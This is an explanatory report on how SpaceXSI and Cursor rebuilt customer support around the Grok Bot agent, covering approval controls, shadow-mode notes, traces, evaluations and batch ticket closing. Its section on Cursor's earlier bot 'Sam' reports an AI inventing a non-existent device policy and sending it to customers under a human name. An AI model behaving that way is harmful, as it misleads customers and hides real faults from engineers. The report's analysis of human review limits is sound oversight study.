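# How SpaceXSI and Cursor rebuilt customer support around Grok Bot

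## What is Grok Bot, and how did two support teams become one?

Grok Bot is an AI agent from SpaceXSI, the artificial intelligence division of the rocket and satellite company SpaceX. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks in other software instead of only answering questions. A customer describes a job in a chat message, and the Bot signs in to the programs it needs and does the job there. Companies use it for sales research, recruiting and purchasing, among other things. SpaceXSI (2026) reported in September that it had started using Grok Bot for its own customer support, just as its support team was merging with that of Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had bought. The company says the merged team received 175% more requests and hired nobody. This claim bears directly on how far agents can replace people whose job is to read requests and act on them,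 but it comes from the company that sells the agent.

### Two companies and their names

The division began as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which announced the Grok chatbot in November 2023. The dated list of posts on SpaceXSI's website shows that SpaceX announced on February 2, 2026 that it had acquired xAI. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Debuts Expanded Version of Grok AI Model* puts the combined company's reported value at about $1.25 trillion. Under SpaceX, the unit was first called SpaceXAI, the name Peers used in July in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, and is now called SpaceXSI. The website doesn't reliably show when the name changed, because the company has added the new name to old announcements. For example, a May 2026 notice about a computing deal with Anthropic now lists SpaceXSI as the signatory.

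Cursor is an AI coding assistant that drafts and edits software alongside a human programmer. Its maker, Anysphere, sells it by subscription to individuals, teams and large enterprises, and much of the Fortune 500 uses its tools, according to TNW's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot as the agent race moves to office work*. In June 2026, four days after its own stock market listing, SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere for $60 billion in stock. Forrester's *Will Enterprises Ever Choose SpaceX’s Grok And Cursor?* calls the deal the largest acquisition of a venture-backed startup on record. The two companies were already working together, and in July they jointly introduced a model, Grok 4.5.

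Grok Bot seems to have originated at Cursor. TNW reported in July that Cursor was building a general-purpose office agent under the code name Sand. Shortly before the deal closed, Kay reported in *Cursor Maps Out Branding, Other Changes as SpaceX Acquisition Nears*, citing people familiar with a staff meeting, that Sand might go on sale as Grok Bot and that the Cursor name would probably disappear from new products. Customers still sign in to the finished product with a Cursor account, and the Bots run in Cursor's cloud.

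Cursor became part of SpaceXSI on August 14, 2026. The brand has since changed as Kay's sources expected, and by more. In December, Smith (2026) reported in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* that Cursor had become Grok Build. The name is confusing because SpaceXSI had been selling a different coding agent as Grok Build since May. The events covered here took place before Cursor was renamed.

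### What a Bot can do

Grok Bot is a separate product from the Grok chatbot. Each user gets a cloud computer (a machine in a data center, reached over the internet) with a browser, a command line and file storage. The user can set up several Bots for different jobs. The Bots share that computer, each with its own screen, and keep working after the user closes their laptop.

A Bot starts with no access to anything, and the user has to sign it in to each account. SpaceXSI's *Use the computer and apps* describes two ways it can then work. For common services such as Gmail, Slack and Notion, the Bot can use connectors, structured links that let it search, read or send without opening the website. For everything else, it opens the browser and clicks and types as a person would. Using the browser is slower and less reliable, but it lets the Bot use software that has no interface for other programs.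 This is useful in customer support, where staff spend their day moving between a ticket system, billing pages and internal tools of varying age.

A store of saved logins fills in passwords without exposing them to the Bot. When a site requires single sign-on, a passkey or a CAPTCHA, the user takes control of the screen, completes that step and tells the Bot to continue. All of one user's Bots share the same logins, which is convenient but creates security risks.

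Memory makes a Bot more like a standing employee than a fresh chat. It retains a user's preferences, the background to its role and summaries of past work. A user can also demonstrate a task once in the browser and have the Bot turn the recording into a reusable procedure, which can run on a schedule or, in some cases, when a certain event occurs. SpaceXSI's *Frequently asked questions* advises users to have the Bot check the current source before any important decision. This is good advice in support, because a refund policy may have changed since the Bot last used it.

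A Bot can also stop before a sensitive step and ask a person to approve it. According to SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises*, a separate review model called Auto Review judges which steps are risky enough to need approval, and users can add their own rules, such as requiring a Bot to always ask before it sends, deletes or buys anything. If the Bot began the work without a person present, the request expires after about half an hour. The amount of human approval depends on the settings, so two companies running the same Bot may supervise it very differently.

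Grok Bot selects a language model for each task, possibly one from another company, and users cannot see which one it selected. Good results in support would therefore be evidence of the quality of the agent product as a whole, and only indirectly of the Grok models.

### From beta to version 1.0

The Grok Bot beta went live on August 11, 2026. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Bot is live* (2026), an independent log of changes to SpaceXAI's website, recorded it that evening. SpaceXAI's announcement, *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), described a tool that had started as an internal prototype and spread through the company's departments. At first, only subscribers to the most expensive plans could use it. The company widened access on August 21 and again on August 26. In *The Ultimate Guide to Grok Bot*, Beliūnas (2026) calculated that the lowest price for access had fallen from $200 a month to $20 in fifteen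 days.

Large companies got access to Grok Bot on September 3, with two free weeks when they could invite their entire workforce. The release added audit features and controls over who could use Bots and which networks the Bots could reach. Thousands of organizations had already adopted the product, according to SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026).

Until SpaceXSI announced Team Bots on September 28, each Bot belonged to one person. A colleague could have a copy of its setup, but the copy and the original then changed separately. A Team Bot is a Grok Bot that a whole team shares, with common instructions, files, tools and memory. SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026) gives the example of Bots that brief the company's account managers each morning. Each person's conversations with the Bot stay private. In a private chat, the Bot usually uses that person's own cloud computer and, after asking,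 their accounts. In a shared Slack channel, it uses its own computer.

Version 1.0 followed in November, but the exact day is uncertain. SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) is dated November 2, while the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 reported on November 12, in *Grok Bot大升级，AI同事开始抢活干*, that the release had happened early that morning. The new version could join video calls and Microsoft Teams, was better at using a browser, and could offer to take on work that nobody had assigned. 钛媒体 noted that this last ability and several others had already reached users during the beta. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) put the product at 800,000 paid weekly users in early November, with running costs that Musk considered far too high for the revenue.

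The support team's reported results predate both Team Bots and version 1.0. They cover work done by September 22 with a beta that was then six weeks old.

### One ticket from arrival to closure

A support team handles customers' questions and complaints, and its software records and tracks each one as a ticket. SpaceXSI keeps its tickets in a program called Plain.

Suppose a customer pays for SuperGrok, a subscription to the Grok chatbot. Subscribers can link SuperGrok to a Cursor account and use Grok Bot through it, but the link is permanent and they cannot move it themselves. This customer has linked the wrong account, an old one from a previous job, and asks support for help.

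The message becomes a ticket with the customer's name, the text and a status such as "open", and joins a queue. A person or program reads the ticket, sorts it as a billing matter, a product fault or a question that the help pages already answer, and judges how urgent it is. Whoever has the ticket then looks up both accounts, checks that the same person owns them and finds out what the rules allow.

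Nothing has changed for the customer so far. The next steps are write actions, which change something outside the agent: moving the link, issuing a refund, sending the reply. Misreading a ticket wastes some computing time, but acting on the misreading may send someone's account details to the wrong person. As a first safeguard, SpaceXSI confined Grok Bot at the start to internal notes, which customers do not see, and required a person's approval for every write action.

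Some tickets can't be resolved without help, perhaps because it is unclear who owns the old account or because the tool for moving links is broken. These tickets need an escalation, in which an AI agent passes the ticket to a person or support passes it to engineering. Engineers generally work from their own list, which at SpaceXSI is in Linear, a program for tracking faults and planned changes. One fault recorded in Linear can cause many tickets in Plain. *Using Grok Bot to detect and respond to incidents* (Bowie and Hopkinson, 2026) reports that customers sometimes notify support of a failure before the engineers' own alarms go off. Support has no reliable answer to give them yet, and hundreds or thousands of people may be waiting for a reply by the time the failure is repaired.

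The last step is the resolution, when the ticket is closed as solved. Companies count resolutions in different ways. One may wait for the customer to confirm that the problem is gone, while another may count any ticket on which the customer has not written back within a few days. If our customer receives a courteous message explaining that links are permanent and gives up, the ticket is unresolved under the first rule but resolved under the second. A cost or success rate "per resolution" therefore means little until one knows which rule was used.

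The example also helps explain why SpaceXSI would want one support team. The customer's problem involves two companies' systems, because Cursor holds the account that meters Grok Bot use, while SpaceXSI or X, Musk's social network, bills the subscription. Refund policies differ depending on which side took the money. Two separate teams would have had to pass such a ticket back and forth, and more such tickets were bound to come because people could pay for Grok Bot through either company.

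### The post of September 22, 2026

The account of the merged operation comes from *How SpaceXSI is using Grok Bot to scale customer support*, which SpaceXSI posted on its own news page 39 days after Cursor joined. According to SpaceXSI, the two teams began to come together around a much broader range of products. The company expected Grok Bot to bring in another wave of users, and it chose to meet the demand with Grok Bot itself.

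The post is marketing of a kind common among software firms, except that the seller and the satisfied customer are the same company. It compares the product's costs with the fees of rival support tools and reminds readers that their plans already include usage. On September 4 the company had published a similar post about a Bot that examined the company's own supplier contracts and found more than $100,000 in savings. This does not make the support figures false. The company has the ticket records, and no outsider could have counted the tickets. But the company chose which figures to publish and when, and it published them less than three weeks after it began selling Grok Bot to large enterprises.

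The post says the company was still "preparing to launch" Grok Bot when Cursor joined on August 14, but the beta had been out for three days. The phrase may refer to the wider releases later that month. Either way, the merged team had no period of normal business before Grok Bot reached the market, so it has no baseline of its own for measuring the surge in tickets.

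## How much of Cursor's support was already automated?

Cursor's support operation is the closest thing to a baseline for the merged team. AI was already answering Cursor's customers by April 2025, sixteen months before the merger. A fair test of Grok Bot would compare it with the tools Cursor had by then, rather than with people working unaided.

### A support bot named Sam

In April 2025, some programmers found that Cursor logged them out whenever they switched computers. One of them wrote to customer support, and "Sam" replied by email that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature" (quoted in eWeek). Cursor had no such rule, and Sam was an AI program. The customer described the exchange on Reddit and the programming forum Hacker News. Other users called the rule "asinine", and CX Today's *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want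 Out* reports that many announced they were cancelling. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, describes a wave of cancellations but gives no number.

The real cause of the logouts was a bug, which Cursor later fixed. Cursor had changed how it protects sessions, the records a server uses to identify which devices have logged in. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which reproduces a report from The Register, attributes the logouts to a race condition, a fault in which the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first. On slow connections, it created sessions that nobody had asked for.

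Sam's explanation was a hallucination, a false statement that a language model produces as fluently as a true one. Customers had good reason to believe it. It matched what they had seen on their own screens, software companies often limit the number of devices on a subscription, and the explanation came from the company's official support address under a human name. Several customers received the same false rule, according to a New York Times article excerpted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*, so comparing notes would not necessarily have exposed the mistake.

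The false answer could also have hidden the bug. The customer had in effect reported a fault, and Sam replied that the product was working as intended. If the customer had accepted this and never written back, the engineers would have had one less report of the bug, and some companies would have counted the ticket as resolved.

Michael Truell, Cursor's cofounder and chief executive, wrote on Reddit that the rule did not exist and that a "front-line AI support bot" had given a wrong answer. He apologized there and again on Hacker News, where he said the customer had received a refund and Cursor now labeled AI replies to support emails. The labels addressed one of the main complaints. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, wrote that users hate being tricked by a machine posing as a person. But the labels only warn customers to be careful with AI replies and do not make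 those replies more accurate.

Truell also mentioned that Cursor used "AI-assisted responses as the first filter for email support". So AI was the first to deal with a customer's email, and at least some of its answers went out without anyone catching a serious error. This doesn't show how many tickets the AI resolved, because a filter like this can answer far more emails than it resolves. One customer, Melanie Warrick, told Goldman that support had sent her the same canned reply several times, probably written by AI, without fixing her problem, and she gave up on the feature.

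### Eighty percent of whose tickets?

In December 2025, Truell told an audience at Fortune's Brainstorm AI conference in San Francisco that Cursor had automated roughly 80% of its support tickets. It is unclear whether he meant customers' or employees' tickets. *Cursor developed an internal AI Help Desk* (Nolan, 2025) reported the remark for Fortune. On December 9, the day after publication, the article's headline had "employees' support tickets" but its text had "customer support tickets". By the end of March 2026, the text had changed to "employee support tickets", with no note explaining why.

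Cursor had enough customers to bring in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, but it had only a little over 300 employees. Employee tickets would be requests to the company's own help desk, such as asking for access to a program. Automating 80% of those requests would save some trouble but would show almost nothing about customer support.

The 80% figure is Nolan's paraphrase in both versions, so Truell's quoted words do not settle the question. His direct quotations are all about internal tools. He described a system in which staff "can ask any question about the company" and a few engineers who were building custom tools for operations and sales. He also said that Cursor had done a lot of work on "customizing that setup", which probably refers to the system for staff questions and not to tickets, because it follows a sentence about that system in the article.

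All this suggests that he meant employees' tickets. The revised text supports that reading if Nolan or an editor went back and checked. But the revision also restored a missing word elsewhere and removed a repetitive sentence, so an editor may just have matched the text to the headline while tidying up. The original wording is also plausible, because Cursor had been using AI to screen customers' emails since at least April, and "support tickets" from a software company usually means customers' tickets.

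Truell seems somewhat more likely to have meant employees' tickets than customers'. Even if he meant customers' tickets, "automated" could cover anything from sending a complete answer to putting the ticket in the right queue. The 80% figure is therefore too uncertain to use as the starting point for Grok Bot.

### How support engineers worked in March 2026

In *How technical support at Cursor uses Cursor*, Fisher and Hudson give a more detailed account, from inside the company, of how support engineers used Cursor's own coding assistant to investigate customers' problems. They report that over 75% of support interactions ran through Cursor and that this raised each support engineer's throughput 5 to 10 times. Plushcap, an index of company blogs, had listed the post by March 5, 2026, five months before Grok Bot was released.

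Fisher and Hudson treat a difficult ticket as a research problem. In their experience, the slow part was collecting the necessary information from many programs, so the team had Cursor collect it in one place.

An investigation usually begins with the product's code. The engineer enters the customer's symptom in Ask Mode, Cursor's setting for questions about code, and uses it to trace the problem back through the parts of the product that might cause it. If a customer asks why a button is disabled, the explanation might involve the code that draws the button, a rule on the company's servers, or documentation of how the feature should behave. The team keeps all of these open in a single workspace, where Cursor can search them by meaning as well as by exact words.

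The engineer then adds the facts of the case. Cursor connects to other programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link AI tools to outside data, so it can look up the customer's subscription and settings, read old Slack conversations, and retrieve error logs from Datadog, a monitoring service. The logs help the engineer work out whether the problem is repeatable and where it occurred, such as on the customer's machine or in an outside service that Cursor depends on. To find similar cases, the engineer first searches for something exact, such as an error message or request number, and widens the search only if that fails. The best result is a recent discussion that gives a workaround and names whoever is handling the problem.

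In many investigations, the main question is whether the customer has found a bug or the product is behaving as intended. Sam got this question wrong. In the March method, the engineer has Cursor fetch the relevant runbook, an internal troubleshooting guide, and compares it with the evidence. If there is a bug, Cursor turns the findings into a Linear ticket for the engineering team, with the expected behavior, the actual behavior and the steps to reproduce the bug. The ticket instructions forbid vague words like "sometimes" without a concrete condition. If customers keep asking the same question, support staff can ask an agent in Slack to draft a change to the help pages.

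By March the team had automated much of this sequence as well. Four subagents, helper programs that each do one part of a job, worked in parallel. One searched the logs and had to list checks that could disprove its own theory. Another looked for known issues, and a third wrote the engineering ticket. The last drafted a reply to the customer, which had to leave out internal details and could ask for no more than two missing pieces of information. Support staff reviewed the combined output before sending it.

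Sam had no such review, or at least none that stopped the false rule from reaching customers. The March method helps staff research and write, while Sam's emails replaced the staff member's reply. The 75% figure is therefore the share of interactions in which staff used a tool, not the share resolved automatically, so it cannot confirm Truell's 80%. Some of those tickets may still have taken a person considerable effort. Fisher and Hudson do not mention the AI email filter, so it may have kept answering simple questions while engineers used Cursor for the hard ones.

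The claimed gain in throughput of 5 to 10 times seems more likely to apply to the investigations done in Cursor than to the whole team's work. Suppose that every ticket used to take an hour, and that a quarter of them still do because they don't run through Cursor. A hundred tickets would then take at least 25 hours, even if the other 75 took no time, so the team could become at most four times faster. If Cursor made those 75 tickets 5 to 10 times faster, the overall gain would be about 2.5 to 3 times. The whole team could be 5 to 10 times faster only if the tickets outside Cursor were unusually quick to handle, perhaps because a bot answered them.

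More broadly, Fisher and Hudson estimate that the team was up to ten times as productive as with traditional methods. They publish no ticket counts, and they close by inviting readers to get in touch about using Cursor in their customer service. Still, their account of the method is specific enough to be credible as a description of daily work, and even a threefold gain would be large. They describe the support team as small but growing, so the gains had not ended the need for more staff.

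### What each team brought to the merger

No comparable account covers the xAI side. SpaceXSI introduces the two support teams in its September post but doesn't say how automated either one was. Tech Newsday's *SpaceX rolls out Grok AI voice assistant for Starlink customer support* (2026) reported that SpaceX had put a Grok voice agent on Starlink's support line in April 2026, but that line serves satellite internet customers, not users of the Grok chatbot.

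The merged team kept at least some of Cursor's tools. Plain and Linear were among the first programs SpaceXSI connected to Grok Bot. Cursor's support engineers were already sending bug reports to Linear in March, and Plain listed Cursor as a customer by May. Plain's page about Cursor has headings for the size of the support team and its monthly volume, but the figures are blank. Those two figures would give the average number of tickets each person handled before the team began using Grok Bot.

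Cursor had also coped with rapid growth before. Goldman put its annual revenue at $100 million in April 2025, and by November it had passed an annual rate of $1 billion. Revenue is a poor guide to the number of tickets, since one large contract can bring in as much money as thousands of individual subscriptions. But with sales up about tenfold, Cursor must have received many more requests for help, and it handled them with a support team that its own members still called small.

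Some tedious work remained for Grok Bot to take over. Bowie and Hopkinson explain that when an outage affected many customers at once, staff could either answer the tickets one by one over several hours or use a bulk macro, a prewritten message sent to a whole group of tickets. The macro was faster but gave them much less control over who received it. The research tools of March 2026 helped an engineer understand a single problem, but they would have been less useful for sending the right answer to hundreds of people.

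Grok Bot's apparent benefit depends on what it is compared with. In an invented example, a support engineer handles 10 tickets a day by hand and 50 with the March tools, a fivefold gain like the lowest that Fisher and Hudson report. If Grok Bot raised this to 75, the engineer would be handling seven and a half times as many tickets as by hand, but only 50% more than with the tools Cursor already had. Much of any saving that SpaceXSI measures against a team without AI may likewise predate Grok Bot. An improvement on the xAI side might also have come partly from staff there adopting Cursor's existing methods, which they could have done without a new agent.

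## What work did the bots take over, and what did people keep?

With the tools Cursor had in March 2026, support staff investigated problems and drafted replies, and a person sent the result. SpaceXSI wanted Grok Bot to work on each ticket from arrival to closure and to help run the department. Under an approach SpaceXSI calls "crawl, walk, run", the Bot began by writing notes that customers would not see, and by October it was handling the team's messages to customers. At first a person approved every write action. Later, people still approved some of its work, but one approval could cover far more of it. On September 18, for example, a single support engineer approved the closing of 204 tickets.

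### Notes that customers never saw

After connecting Grok Bot to core systems such as Plain and Linear, the team had it act as though it owned the tickets. A Bot in charge of a ticket has to work out what is wrong and commit to a next step, which it could leave to someone else if it only sorted tickets or drafted a paragraph. Staff can then judge whether that step is right.

According to SpaceXSI, the team restricted the Bot to internal notes and required approval for every write action so that it could check how well the Bot understood each problem without affecting customers. Engineers often call this kind of trial shadow mode, because the new system works on real cases while the old one still produces the results.

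In a hypothetical case, a customer named Dana upgrades her Cursor plan, sees two $60 charges in her banking app, and asks support to refund one. Cursor may have charged her twice, or one of the charges may be a hold, an amount that a bank sets aside while a payment goes through and later releases. If it is a hold, a refund would be a mistake, because the bank would also release $60 and Dana would get her upgrade for free.

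Suppose the Bot can read billing records in addition to Plain and Linear. It finds two entries of $60 on Dana's account, searches Linear for a known fault on the upgrade page, finds none, and writes a note proposing a refund. A support employee reads the note, looks up the payments, sees that one is still a hold, and tells Dana to wait a few days. The Bot's mistake takes up a few minutes of the employee's time, and Dana never learns of it.

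It is unclear how the two restrictions fit together, because a Bot that can write only notes has no refunds or replies to submit for approval. Perhaps staff had to approve the notes, or perhaps the Bot could propose a refund and issue it once someone agreed. Staff would have had more work in the first case, because they would still have had to issue the refund and write to the customer instead of just checking and approving the Bot's proposal.

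Starting with notes also reduced the risk of testing Grok Bot without a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the software where an agent can practice. eesel AI's *Grok Bot review* says the August beta had none, so even a test run did real work in real accounts. eesel AI is a competitor with an interest in pointing out gaps, but it bases this claim on Grok Bot's own documentation. An internal note is about the most harmless real work an agent can do in a support queue.

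The strength of such a limit depends on how the company enforces it. SpaceXSI could have given the Bot a Plain account without permission to send messages, so that it could not have contacted a customer even by mistake. Or it could have relied on written instructions telling the Bot to stick to notes. eesel AI says written instructions were the beta's main form of approval control. Auto Review, the separate model that looks for risky steps, was optional, and its settings applied to one desktop at a time. A restriction built into Plain would have been much safer, because language models usually follow written limits but not always.

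The first stage probably saved less labor than it might seem. Suppose an employee working alone needs eight minutes to investigate Dana's ticket and two to answer it. If properly checking the Bot's note replaces the investigation and takes three minutes, the total falls from ten minutes to five. An employee who approves the note at a glance finishes sooner, but sends Dana a refund that Cursor doesn't owe her. So some of the possible time savings come from checking less, which is safe only if the Bot is reliable.

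### Traces and evaluations

As the results improved, the team added traces and evaluations to every run. A trace is a step-by-step record of what the Bot read, decided and did. The note on Dana's ticket shows only that the Bot proposed the wrong thing, while the trace shows that it opened the list of charges but never checked the status of each payment. Someone can then add an instruction to check the status before proposing a refund. Without the trace, the team might have blamed the refund policy and rewritten it instead.

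An evaluation is a scored check of whether a run was correct. For billing tickets, it might test whether the Bot looked up the payment status and whether its proposal matched what the employee finally did. Scores from many runs would show whether the new instruction had worked and whether it had caused a new problem, such as making the Bot hesitate to refund customers whom Cursor had actually charged twice.

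Teams at Grab, a Southeast Asian ride-hailing and delivery company, released a support bot in Slack without such checks. They could give the bot different instructions and tools in each channel, and they hoped it would save them work. Grab's engineers said there were "no real evaluations, just optimism that it would work". They concluded that a bot good enough for a demonstration may be far from ready for daily use.

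If SpaceXSI evaluates every run, a program almost certainly does much of the scoring, because people with time to grade every run could answer the tickets themselves. A fixed rule can confirm that the Bot opened the right page. Judging whether an explanation is true is harder, and companies often use a second language model for that. The second model may make the same mistakes as the first. In 2025, Cursor's email bot, Sam, invented a plausible rule, and a scoring model that had not seen Cursor's real policy might well have passed it.

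Good scores on a few runs are also weak evidence that serious errors are rare. If staff check *n* randomly chosen runs and find no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 clean runs, the rate could still be about 1%. For a team receiving a hypothetical 2,000 tickets a day, that could mean 20 serious errors every day. Unusual problems are the hardest to test because 300 runs may include only two or three of them.

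The support team had little time to collect this evidence, because only five weeks passed between the merger and the closing of the 204 tickets. Other teams at the company had been running Bots for months, according to the news site Forkast, so the support team may have had some experience to draw on. But doing well at researching sales prospects doesn't show that a Bot can interpret a refund policy.

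### Writing to customers

Bowie and Hopkinson wrote on October 20 that the team used a Support Bot to communicate with customers. SpaceXSI had already said in September that Grok Bot's role included resolving individual tickets. So the restriction to notes had ended, at least for some tickets. It is unclear when it ended, which tickets were affected, and whether a person still approves each reply.

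Langfuse, which makes software for tracing and evaluating AI agents, recommends a similar sequence for support chatbots. The agent starts offline. Once its drafts are good enough that the support team wants to use them, it drafts replies for staff to edit and send. It answers customers directly only when staff think well of its work and change little in its drafts in every ticket category. This standard is stricter than "more reliable", which is how SpaceXSI described the results that led it to add traces and evaluations.

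Scoring the bot separately on each category of ticket is important. If 95 of every 100 tickets are about passwords and five are about refunds, a bot that gets every password ticket right and every refund ticket wrong is correct 95% of the time, but it should not handle refunds. With separate scores, a company could let the bot answer password questions on its own and keep a person in charge of refunds for much longer.

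Refunds are an obvious place for such a limit. ChatPRD publishes a recipe, separate from SpaceXSI's own setup, for a Grok Bot support agent that resolves customers' problems but needs approval for refunds.

*Building an accounting team with Grok Bot* (Bains, Smerdon and Jenks, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in SpaceXSI's accounting department. Five Team Bots each run a whole process, such as setting up accounts or collecting payments, and involve a person when something needs judgment or approval. The Bots appear on the department's organization chart, where Billing Support Bot, for example, reports to the billing lead. Every Bot thus has a human manager, who presumably has to answer for its mistakes. A ticket like Dana's might concern either department, and it is unclear how the departments divide such questions.

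A Bot can ask before it acts or report afterwards. SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) includes a picture of a user's messages from several Bots. One Bot needs approval for a slide deck, another has drafted eight introductions for the user to send, and a third reports that a launch post is already live. In support, either arrangement could produce the same record of answered tickets, but staff can stop a false statement only if the Bot asks before sending it.

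If Dana's ticket arrived at this later stage, Support Bot might find the hold and tell her to wait, without anyone at the company reading her message. If it found a real double charge, it might prepare a refund for an employee to approve. This would save most of the work in either case, but it would also remove the employee who caught the Bot's first mistake. The company would then depend on its evaluations, or on Dana's complaints, to find the next one.

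### Improving the operation as a whole

SpaceXSI says the Bot also came to help the team "understand and improve the operation as a whole", which involves looking at many tickets together. An employee who answers 40 tickets a day might not notice that 30 customers across the company have mistaken a hold for a second charge that week. A program that reads the whole queue could detect the pattern and suggest a sentence for the payment page so that customers wouldn't need to write in.

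ChatPRD's recipe also includes an agent that suggests improvements to the help pages. Cursor's staff could already ask an agent to draft such changes in March, before Grok Bot. An agent that does this continuously might still be more useful, because employees tend to put off documentation when the queue is long.

The support team needs engineering's help to fix product faults. Forkast describes an engineering Bot inside the company that reproduces a bug, files a ticket and hands the repair to a debugging Bot. The support team had connected its own Bot to Linear, so Bots could in principle handle every step from a customer's complaint to a proposed repair. It is unclear whether this has happened with a support ticket. If it does, a wrong diagnosis could pass through several steps before an engineer sees it.

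Somebody also has to keep the Bot's instructions up to date. In the shared Team Bots that SpaceXSI introduced in late September, each user has separate memories, but the whole team shares the Bot's skills. If an employee explains bank holds to the Bot in a private conversation, the Bot may therefore improve only for that employee until someone adds the explanation to the shared instructions. The work is similar to maintaining a staff handbook, but a mistake in the Bot's instructions can reach customers much faster.

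### How IncidentWatch finds a problem

Bowie and Hopkinson's most detailed example of this wider work is the handling of incidents, which are failures that affect many customers at once. Two Bots work alongside Support Bot on these. IncidentWatch monitors the queue for spikes in similar tickets and alerts the team. IncidentSweep finds the tickets that belong to an incident and closes them together after a person approves the batch.

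To find a spike in tickets, a program has to group similar ones and detect when a group is too large. Grouping is difficult because customers describe the same fault in different ways. One writes "you charged me twice" and another writes "why does my card say $120?" A search for "twice" would miss the second ticket, but a language model can group the two by meaning.

The second decision is statistical. If Cursor normally gets two complaints about double charges per hour, arriving independently, eight or more would arrive in the same hour by chance about once in 900 hours, or every five or six weeks. An alert set at eight would therefore raise few false alarms for that category, but a program that watched 100 such categories would raise one about every nine hours. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but delay the real ones. IncidentWatch may work differently, but any system of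 this kind has to make the same compromise.

A false alarm from IncidentWatch wastes some staff time but doesn't affect customers, so raising these alerts is a good task for a Bot to do without prior approval. People on the team receive the alerts and can check whether a problem is real before anyone acts on it.

Such a system might have helped with the logout bug of April 2025. Sam gave several customers the same false explanation, and each exchange could look like an ordinary question about the rules. Grouping the complaints might have led engineers to suspect that something had broken. The system would have been less useful if the complaints had come in slowly over several weeks, because they might not have caused a noticeable spike.

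### What can one approval check?

On September 18, IncidentSweep cleared 204 tickets in about ten minutes, while a support engineer reviewed and approved the batch. That is about three seconds per ticket, enough time to read about 12 words at a normal speed of 240 words a minute. If the ten minutes included the review, the engineer cannot have read all the tickets carefully. A review that began earlier could have been more thorough.

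An engineer can still check a good deal in ten minutes. The most important checks are whether engineers have repaired the fault, whether the message to customers is accurate, and whether the Bot chose tickets sensibly. These apply to the whole batch, so one person can do them once for all 204 customers. The engineer can also look for tickets that seem out of place, such as any that arrived before the incident began.

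Mistakes in individual tickets are much harder to find. Suppose ten of the 204 tickets do not belong in the batch. Reading 20 tickets at random, at 20 seconds each, takes an engineer almost seven minutes and gives about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the ten. Raising the chance to 95% would require reading 52 tickets, which would take over 17 minutes. If only two tickets do not belong, a sample of 20 will miss both about 81% of the time.

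An invented variation on Dana's problem shows how such mistakes could arise. This time, a faulty update to the upgrade page does charge customers twice. Sixty people complain, engineers repair the page and the company refunds the extra payments. IncidentSweep gathers the 60 tickets and prepares a message saying that the refund is on its way. But five of the customers had only a hold, so they won't get a refund. A sixth was charged twice and has also asked to cancel. All 60 tickets mention a double charge, so someone glancing at the list would probably not notice that these six are different.

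Ricksoft, which sells a bulk editor for the ticketing system Jira, gives a similar made-up example in its marketing. An outage affecting three services produces 310 tickets, some from customers and some from automatic alerts. All of them need closing after the repair, but about 90 need a different note because those customers must remove a temporary workaround. The example is realistic in that tickets with the same cause can need different answers.

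A Bot could solve this by writing a separate message for each customer, but the engineer would have far more to check. At 60 words each, 204 messages would take about 51 minutes to read. A single standard message takes seconds to check but will be wrong for some customers. The best compromise may be to divide the batch into a few groups with one message each and leave doubtful tickets for individual replies. It is unclear how many different messages IncidentSweep sent on September 18.

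The engineer also needs to see which tickets the Bot left out, because a list of selected tickets doesn't show the affected customers it missed. Wrongly including a ticket usually does more harm than missing one, because the customer gets an answer to someone else's problem and the ticket closes, while a missed ticket stays open and someone can still answer it. It would therefore be safer to have the Bot leave out any ticket it is unsure about.

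Bowie and Hopkinson compare the sweep with the team's older methods of individual replies and bulk macros. They estimate that individual replies would have taken hours, which is plausible, since 204 replies at two minutes each would take almost seven hours. Replying one by one lets a person notice that a customer also wants to cancel, although someone sending the same answer for the hundredth time may stop reading closely. Mistakes would also tend to affect one customer at a time, and the employee could correct the reply after the first complaint, whereas a faulty batch reaches every customer before anyone complains.

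A bulk macro also sends its prewritten message quickly, so IncidentSweep's main advantage would be a better choice of recipients. A person typically selects tickets for a macro with simple filters, such as label and arrival time, which catch unrelated tickets and miss some affected ones. A language model can read what each customer wrote, so its selection should usually be more accurate.

Filters are predictable. An employee who selects every ticket labeled "billing" since noon knows the exact rule, even if it is a poor one. A language model's selection is harder to state as a rule, so the engineer has to judge it by its results. The claim that the sweep gives the team more control is reasonable, but the best evidence for it would be the number of customers who wrote back because the answer did not fit their problem. A low number among the 204 would justify larger batches, while a high number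 would mean that the team lost some of the time saved on September 18 to extra work over the following days.

The sweep seems the best of the three methods for a large incident with a simple cause and a confirmed fix. For an incident like the double charges, where customers are owed different things, a person should probably read any ticket that involves money. The table shows how SpaceXSI had divided the work by October 20, 2026.

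| Task | Who does it | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating tickets and proposing the next step | Grok Bot | How often its proposals are right |
| Watching the queue for spikes | IncidentWatch | How it groups tickets and when it raises an alert |
| Write actions during the first stage | Grok Bot, with a person's approval | Whether these included replies and refunds |
| Finding and closing tickets after an incident | IncidentSweep, with a support engineer's approval | How much of each ticket the engineer reads |
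| Communicating with customers | Support Bot | Whether a person approves each reply |
| Analyzing and improving the support operation | People, with Grok Bot's help | Which improvements came from the Bot |
| Correcting the Bot after a bad run | People, using traces and evaluations | How much time this takes |
| Responding to an alert from IncidentWatch | People | How much of the response they hand to other Bots |
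| Refunds and account changes after the first stage | Unclear | Whether the Bot can make them alone |
| Tickets that the Bot cannot resolve | Unclear | How many there are and who receives them |

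## What do the ticket and hiring figures show?

SpaceXSI reported on September 22 that the merged support team had seen a 175% increase in tickets and had not needed to hire anyone. The company said that without Grok Bot it "might have hired 200 additional people". It could count the tickets in its ticket software, but it had to estimate the 200 hires, and it doesn't explain how it did so in the opening of the post, where both figures appear.

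### A 175% rise over what?

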